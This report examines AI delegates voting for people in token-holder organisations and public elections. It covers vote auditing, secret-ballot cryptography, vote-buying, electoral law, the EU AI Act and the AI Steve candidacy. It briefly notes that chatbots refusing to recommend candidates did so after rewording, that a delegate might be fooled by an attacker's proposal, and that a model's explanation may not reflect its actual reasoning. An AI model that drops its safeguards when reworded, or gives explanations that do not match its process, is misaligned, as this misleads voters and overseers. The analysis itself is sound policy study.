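Even a delegate that always voted for Dana's settled view would probably disagree with her at least once in 30 checks, because she makes mistakes too. If she accidentally gives the opposite of her settled view 10% of the time, the delegate would have only about a 4% chance of matching all 30 of her answers (0.9³⁰). She would have to review each disagreement and decide whether she or the delegate had made the mistake, and she might be tempted to side with the delegate.

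Members who use the same model could share the work of checking its votes. If 59 randomly chosen members each check one random vote and none finds a disagreement, they can rule out an average error rate of 5% across all members. But an average just below 5% could mean that the delegate makes occasional mistakes for everyone, or that it is always wrong for nearly one member in twenty. A shared audit would not distinguish these cases unless it also compared groups of members.

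Random checks of an AI delegate's votes are least informative about rare, important votes. Suppose a DAO holds 200 votes a year, and two of them could empty its treasury. A random sample of 59 has about a 50% chance of missing both. Even if a token holder checked both and agreed with the delegate each time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the delegate's error rate for such votes would still be 78%.

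Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). In ten of them, the attackers bought enough tokens to vote immediately and take the treasury. Another DAO, Indexed Finance, nearly lost funds to an attacker's proposal because few members were paying attention. A prominent member raised the alarm, and enough people voted against the proposal at the last minute. An AI delegate would have been available to vote, but it might have believed the attacker's description of the proposal.

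Buterin's stewards would pass important decisions to their owners, which makes sense but may save less time than it seems. Messias and Ide had GPT-5 sort 3,981 forum proposals by importance, and it rated 1,097 (28%) as highly important. It put 72% of the proposals about security and incidents in the lowest category. Many of these may have been routine updates, but an attacker would try to make a dangerous proposal look like one. Disguising a proposal works less well against fixed rules. For example, a rule could require the owner's signature before a delegate can approve any change to the voting software, or any payments that together exceed 1% of the treasury in a month.

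Dana also has little reason to do all this checking, because 400 votes out of perhaps ten million are so few that finding an error will almost never change a result. Beccuti and Schneider studied how a DAO could pay its delegates to become informed, and found that a fixed budget limits how accurate a large group of them can be. Paying members to check their AI delegates could face a similar limit.

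### Secret votes that the voter can check

Any record that lets a voter check how her proxy voted could also prove that vote to someone else. A buyer could pay her after seeing the record, and an employer or violent partner could demand to see it. The Dutch secret ballot avoids this problem, but also stops voters from checking what their proxies did. Many online token-holder organisations (DAOs) publish every wallet's votes, which lets token holders check their delegates but also lets buyers and coercers check how a holder voted.

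Buterin proposes zero-knowledge proofs that let people show they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet or their choice. This would make bribery harder and stop members from copying the largest holders. A DAO would also need to hide each vote's weight, since a vote worth exactly 4.37% of all tokens could identify its owner. Messias and Ide describe a related system, Kite, that lets people delegate privately. But if everyone delegated privately, outsiders might no longer be able to discover that one delegate held over half the delegated votes, as happened at ENS, unless the system published each delegate's total.

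BeTrueCore would use Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI). Voters send encrypted votes to a coordinator and can secretly replace them until voting ends, so Dana could show a buyer the vote her delegate cast but couldn't prove that she hadn't replaced it. After the vote closes, the coordinator publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it counted the final votes correctly. It can still read the votes, so members have to trust it to keep them secret. BeTrueCore would also hide all totals until the end, which stops people from copying the majority but doesn't prevent bribery.

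Dana could also receive a receipt that convinces only her. It would prove that either the delegate voted no or whoever made the receipt had Dana's secret key. Dana knows she didn't make it, so she can conclude that the delegate voted no, but a buyer can't, because Dana could have forged it. The protection ends if the buyer gets her key or watches her use it.

AI delegates create a new way to buy votes, since a buyer could pay for control of a delegate's instructions and get all its future votes. Secure hardware could make this easier if it publicly certifies which instructions a delegate is running, because the buyer can then check that the seller has kept the deal. To prevent this, the seller would need to be able to change the instructions without anyone else finding out.

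Audits could also reveal less. The delegate's hardware could compare Dana's 59 answers with the delegate's votes and report only how many matched. Someone who knew her answers couldn't tell from a count of 57 which two votes differed, but could infer every vote from a count of 59. Dana could also test the delegate on old or invented proposals, where its responses wouldn't be real votes that she could sell.

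The profile would remain sensitive even if every vote stayed secret. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in software at NEAR AI and exposed users' account details (Park, 2026, *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach*). The company found no sign that anyone had accessed stored private chats or uploaded files. A thief who did get a twin's profile could give it to a similar model to predict how its owner would vote on proposals not yet made.

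## Whether a machine may cast a citizen's ballot

An online token-holder organisation counts any vote with a valid signature, whether a person or a program sent it. In a public election, only people authorised by electoral law may vote, either for themselves or as someone else's proxy. The law does not allow software to do either, though some writers think it eventually could.

### The case for a personal political proxy

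Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue for AI proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say citizens elect representatives because they can't all fit into a legislature and don't have time to follow everything it does. But citizens vote only every few years and send their representatives only rough signals in between. A candidate who wins an election about immigration and taxes then decides many things that hardly came up in the campaign. An AI system that knew a citizen's views in detail could pass on far more of them.

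At first, the system would only advise its owner on candidates, donations and ballot measures. It would infer the owner's preferences from past votes and conversations where possible, and ask otherwise. People might then be able to vote on hundreds of questions instead of a handful. Schneier and Sanders suggest, "far more speculatively", that people could authorise the system to vote for them. Governments could then consult voters continuously and offer them more choices than yes or no. At present, a popular idea can fail because of one badly worded clause, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. In the most radical version, millions of AI proxies would form a legislature, debate bills and vote on them, and consult their owners on the issues those owners cared about most.

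Schneier and Sanders think AI proxies could make politics more equal. A minority spread thinly over many districts may never elect anyone, and poorer people vote less often even in referendums. But an ordinary referendum already counts every ballot equally, so a proxy would add only the votes of people who now stay at home. The six models in the Brazilian experiment were less accurate for people without a university education, which suggests that a proxy might misrepresent many of these new voters.

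They also suggest AI representatives for children, animals and future generations, which would help make policy but have no vote. These would be even harder to check, because an animal or an unborn person can't correct a mistake.

One proposed way to reduce errors is for a proxy to guess its owner's view, check the guess with the owner and learn how often it needs to ask. Owners who wanted few mistakes, however, could still have to do much of the work themselves. Suppose a ballot has 200 questions. The proxy is 95% sure of its owner's answer on 120 of them, 80% sure on 50 and 60% sure on 30, and these estimates are accurate. If it never asks, it will cast 6 + 10 + 12 = 28 wrong votes on average. Asking about the 30 questions it is least sure of cuts this to 16. Asking about the next 50 as well cuts it to six, but at ten minutes a question, the owner would spend over 13 hours answering.

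Schneier and Sanders accept that the idea of AI proxies fails if people have to worry that a proxy will misunderstand them, favour the company that built it or be hacked. Their most basic concern is that citizens who leave the arguing to their proxies might end up with few convictions to represent, because people form political preferences by learning and arguing. For now, they want AI to help people take part in politics.

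### Why a prediction is not a vote

Lazar and Manuali judge proposals like this by six things that democracy can provide. It can treat citizens as equals, give them control over those who govern, and let them take part in public life. It can also help people with conflicting interests live together, let them try to change one another's minds, and make use of what they collectively know.

The point about control explains why predicting a vote differs from casting one. A pollster who knew how every citizen would vote would still have no authority to appoint a government. A prediction is evidence of what people want, whereas voting is an act that helps give someone power. A citizen who ticks the wrong box by mistake has still voted, but if software ticks the wrong box based on a prediction, the ballot records a choice that nobody made.

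This is a strong objection to filling in ballots for people who haven't asked for it. It is weaker against a proxy that its owner has knowingly appointed, since appointing it is also an act. The owner wouldn't know what questions would come up, but neither do people who elect a member of parliament for five years.

Lazar and Manuali also care about how a decision is made, not just whether it is good. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. A procedure for settling conflicts should therefore be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and they argue that language models can't meet these standards. Their argument is strongest against a model that reads everyone's opinions and writes the decision itself. If each proxy instead cast one ballot and officials counted them as usual, the count would be as transparent as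 it is today.

The losing side could still doubt that the ballots reflected citizens' wishes. Suppose ten million proxies vote, and a proposal passes by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of 100,000 votes. If 5% of the proxies voted against their owners' wishes, 500,000 ballots would be wrong, five times the margin. The errors might have cancelled out, but nobody could show this without asking the owners, which would amount to holding another vote.

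They also object that a proxy built from a survey treats its owner's opinions as fixed. They accept that asking the owner again could help, though, as with Habermolt, it wouldn't replace debate among the citizens themselves. They add that people who take part in politics often come up with new policies, which agents that extrapolate from existing opinions might never produce.

Schneier and Sanders's best reply is that this objection compares the proxy with an ideal citizen. Most parents don't have time to read the books their children's schools assign, and few people know what cases their local court is hearing. Institutions already decide these matters without asking them. Even an imperfect proxy might give people more influence over questions they now have no say in. The argument is much weaker for a general election, where most people already vote and choosing among a few parties takes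 relatively little time.

Lazar and Manuali could answer that more voting doesn't necessarily mean more control, and the political scientist David Altman (2026) gives a reason in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*. Votes that citizens start can act as a "safety valve" for discontent. But AI makes it cheaper to draft a proposal, collect signatures and persuade voters, so such votes could become more frequent while public debate gets worse. He describes an invented campaign in 2029, in which an AI system exploits public anxiety to pass a mass deportation law with 58% of the vote. The example is a warning, not evidence that this will happen. But if AI systems wrote most of the 200 questions on a ballot and then answered them, citizens might have little to do with either the questions or the answers.

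The two sides agree more about AI advice than about AI voting. Lazar and Manuali think an AI representative might reflect people's preferences more faithfully than many politicians do. They call the experiment worth running but conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea". They would rather use language models to help people find, translate and understand political information.

### Who may vote for someone else

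British law allows proxy voting, but the proxy must be human. Under the Representation of the People Act 2000, a proxy must be old enough to vote, hold a qualifying citizenship and have no legal incapacity to vote. The word "person" in a British statute can include a company, but neither a company nor software would meet the age requirement.

France's electoral code requires a proxy to have the right to vote, which software doesn't have. A proxy can act for at most two people, only one of whom may have made the arrangement in France. The voter can cancel the arrangement at any time, or vote in person if they reach the polling station before the proxy does.

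Germany doesn't allow even human proxies. Under its Federal Electoral Act, people can vote only once and only personally. Voters who can't read, or whose disability prevents them from voting alone, may have a helper. The helper may only give technical help in carrying out a decision the voter has made and expressed, and must not replace or change it. Under the criminal code, a helper who casts a vote without such a decision is voting without authority and faces up to five years in prison. This comes close to making it a crime to cast someone's vote based on a prediction of what they would choose.

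Changing the Federal Electoral Act might not be enough to let software vote in Germany. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting computers in the 2005 federal election was unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. That standard would be very hard to meet with a language model that turned private profiles into ballots.

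American states don't use proxies in public elections, but federal law gives some voters a right to assistance. Under Section 208 of the Voting Rights Act, voters who need help because of blindness, disability or an inability to read or write can get it from "a person of the voter's choice", except their employer, their union or an agent of either. Federal law generally uses "person" for individuals and organisations, so a chatbot almost certainly couldn't be the chosen helper. Software can still be part of the equipment, as it is in voting machines that read the ballot aloud and record the voter's choices. The voter could also choose a human helper who uses a translation app.

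The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* in 2002. The code isn't binding, but the European Court of Human Rights refers to it. The code calls for very strict rules on proxy voting and a limit on how many proxies one voter may hold, so it assumes that the proxy is a voter too. It accepts electronic voting if the system is safe, reliable and transparent, and if voters can confirm and correct their votes. A country could follow the code and let people vote through a machine, but letting a machine choose for them would not fit the code's rule that voting must be individual.

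The code also treats secrecy as a duty, not just a right. Lavi, who wants every citizen to have an AI agent, argues that people have become used to giving up privacy and might no longer need political anonymity if power were spread among everyone. But a voter can have reason to fear an employer or a relative even in a country where nobody fears the government.

### Copying the machine's answer

In all four countries, a voter may ask a chatbot whom to support and then mark the ballot accordingly. The Venice Commission's code doesn't rule this out. Electoral law forbids bribes and threats, but voters may take advice from anyone and don't have to give reasons for their choice. A British or French proxy could also consult a chatbot before voting on someone else's behalf.

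The restrictions mostly cover what people do at the polling station. German voters may not take photographs or film in the booth, so they can't upload a picture of the ballot from there. Texas bans using phones within 100 feet of a voting station, but voters can bring written notes. In Britain, the Ballot Secrecy Act 2023 makes it an offence to accompany a voter to the booth, or stand nearby, in order to influence the vote. The Act was aimed at people, such as a domineering relative, rather than at a list of names on a phone.

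Someone voting by post can go through the whole ballot with a chatbot at home. German postal voters must sign a declaration that they marked the ballot themselves, or that a helper marked it as they wished. A voter who copied every choice from a chatbot can sign this truthfully.

The law therefore allows software to give information and recommend a vote, but not to enter a default vote or to vote without review. A voter who copies every recommendation has to look at each name and can still stop, even if they have thought no more about the choices than a voter who lets a default stand. Copying also takes time, which would make it hard to hold the frequent votes on hundreds of questions that Schneier and Sanders imagine.

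### The European Union's rule on influencing voters

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of the systems that advise voters. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems have extra duties, including risk assessment, record-keeping, human oversight and security. Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk those systems whose providers intend them to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Recital 62 explains that such systems could cause undue outside interference with the right to vote, and harm democracy and the rule of law.

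The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk under point 8(b) if its intended purpose is to influence voters and people are directly exposed to its output, whether or not it succeeds. The examples include chatbots that argue for a candidate, systems that target political advertising, and AI voting advice applications that ask for a user's views and name the closest party. "Elections" include local ones, but nothing in the draft suggests that the term covers votes at company meetings.

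Systems that schedule rallies, analyse donor records or scan ballots for counting are not high-risk under this rule, and neither are neutral chatbots that tell people where and when to vote. A questionnaire with fixed scoring doesn't count as an AI system, so the Wahl-O-Mat would probably fall outside the Act. However, a chatbot that did the same job would be high-risk if its provider offered it for that purpose.

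General-purpose chatbots are the difficult case. According to the draft, a chatbot is not high-risk under point 8(b) if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice, or if it gives only neutral facts about elections. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, concludes that a chatbot without such safeguards could be high-risk, but that the draft doesn't make this clear enough. The draft also doesn't specify how reliable the safeguards must be. Some chatbots at first refused to recommend a candidate to American voters but did so after a change of wording, and it is hard to tell from the draft whether such a refusal would be sufficient.

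A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk category if it does only a limited task. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists four grounds for this exemption: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a tool that checks the tone of a campaign text someone has written. A personal AI delegate could hardly qualify, even if its owner approved each vote, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people and a delegate needs a profile of its owner's politics.

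Read literally, point 8(b) would cover software that recommends a vote but not software that casts one without showing anyone its choice. Such software would affect the result, but the Act excludes systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to. A court might well reject this reading, because the Act's own examples of excluded systems are tools for organising campaigns. The gap makes no difference while software can't legally vote, but a country that wanted to allow software to vote couldn't rely on point 8(b) for protection.

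The high-risk duties for this category don't apply until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. France's presidential election in the spring of 2027 will take place without them. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could launch a voting adviser in November 2027 and have no high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the regulation is unclear on this.

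### Who answers for an AI delegate

Voters can ask a member of parliament why she supported a bill, blame her for it and elect someone else. With an AI delegate, these forms of accountability apply to different parties, if they apply at all. The maker trains the model and the operator runs the voting service built on it, though one company may do both.

| | What they control | What they can answer for | What a dissatisfied voter can do |
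|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The profile, and how often to check the delegate | Careless instructions and votes left unchecked | Correct the profile or stop using the delegate |
| Maker | The model's training and default opinions | Bias and weaknesses that testing could have found | Choose a service that uses another model |
| Operator | Instructions, sources, updates and records | Altered instructions, poor testing and missing records | Change services or complain to a regulator |
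| Model | Nothing independently of the others | Nothing, though it can produce an explanation | Switch it off |

The model can answer questions, but its explanation may not match how it reached the vote, and blaming it achieves nothing. Switching it off does little to replace it if other services use the same model. Switching it off also can't recover a vote already cast, because nobody can identify one person's secret ballot among the others.

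*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can shift blame for what an AI proxy does. In its example, a designer named Maya has an AI twin that attends meetings for her and agrees to a deadline she would have questioned. Her colleagues may blame her because the twin was acting as her, while the company that sold it denies responsibility because the twin had learned from her data. A voter and a voting service could have the same argument over a vote based on a misread profile.

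Under one proposal, people would give separate permission each time a digital twin, an AI system that acts for them, gets more authority. A system that drafts a person's emails would need new consent before accepting contracts for them, and by the same logic, one that recommends votes would need new consent before casting them. The proposal also includes records that show whether an action came from the person, the twin, a person using the twin or an institution relying on it.

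Records of what an AI did on someone's behalf are much harder to keep for elections than for office work, because linking a vote to a voter defeats the secret ballot. A fund manager doesn't face this conflict, since a fund's votes are public and its manager has a legal duty to clients. Cryptographic proofs might show that the right model ran without revealing the vote, but they couldn't show whether the vote matched the voter's wishes.

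The operator is the best party to hold responsible first, because it writes the instructions, can test the whole system before an election and decides what records to keep. If the fault was in the model, the operator could then try to recover its losses from the maker. Under the AI Act's broadly similar approach, a company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk voting adviser takes on the provider's duties, even if another company trained the model. People who build a delegate purely for their own use don't have the duties of a business that uses AI.

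Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to give access to their systems, explain them and preserve documents. Its remit includes systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Regulators can therefore question and punish a company, but voters can't remove it as they can a politician. If most people's delegates ran on one company's model, that company could keep its influence through many elections.

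### AI Steve

In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve", an AI avatar with his face. Endacott said he was frustrated with ordinary politics and wanted to connect people with their member of parliament, according to Reuters' *Could this AI avatar be elected to the UK parliament?* (2024). The avatar would talk to residents at any hour about anything from housing to bin collection, and turn their ideas into policies. Five hundred "validators" would then vet the policies, and Endacott would take the results to parliament.

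Endacott would have cast the votes. The Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, told Reuters that the member of parliament would be the elected candidate, not any AI application the candidate used. The House of Commons allows proxies for some absences, such as serious illness or a new baby, but another member must cast the vote. Legally, AI Steve was therefore an adviser, and Endacott could have ignored it.

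Several groups would have shaped the advice. Euronews (2024) reported that the campaign's website invited people to become "creators" by talking to the avatar about new policies. Validators had to "spend just minutes a week" on stopping "daft policies". But Endacott also ran Neural Voice, the company behind the avatar, as The Conversation noted. His company could have changed how the avatar summarised what residents told it, or which ideas it developed, before any validator saw the result. Because the candidate and the operator were in effect the same person, it was at least clear who was responsible.

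If a simple majority of the 500 validators had decided, 251 people could have controlled the outcome in a constituency of 74,786, about one for every 300 registered voters. If only 50 validators had looked at a particular policy, 26 would have been enough. Endacott, however, told Reuters that "nobody could easily hack the validators". Voters in Brighton would have had no formal way to remove a validator who served them badly.

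AI Steve got 179 votes (0.3%) and came last of eight candidates, according to the UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. Endacott had planned to have more validators than that. The result is poor evidence of how people would feel about a personal AI proxy, because voters were choosing one representative for the whole constituency and the Green Party was expected to keep the seat.

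If Endacott had won, he could have switched AI Steve off the day after the election, and voters could not have removed him for it until the next general election. British voters can force an earlier contest through a recall petition only in a few situations, such as when their MP receives a prison sentence or a long suspension from the Commons, and breaking a promise to follow an AI system isn't one of them.
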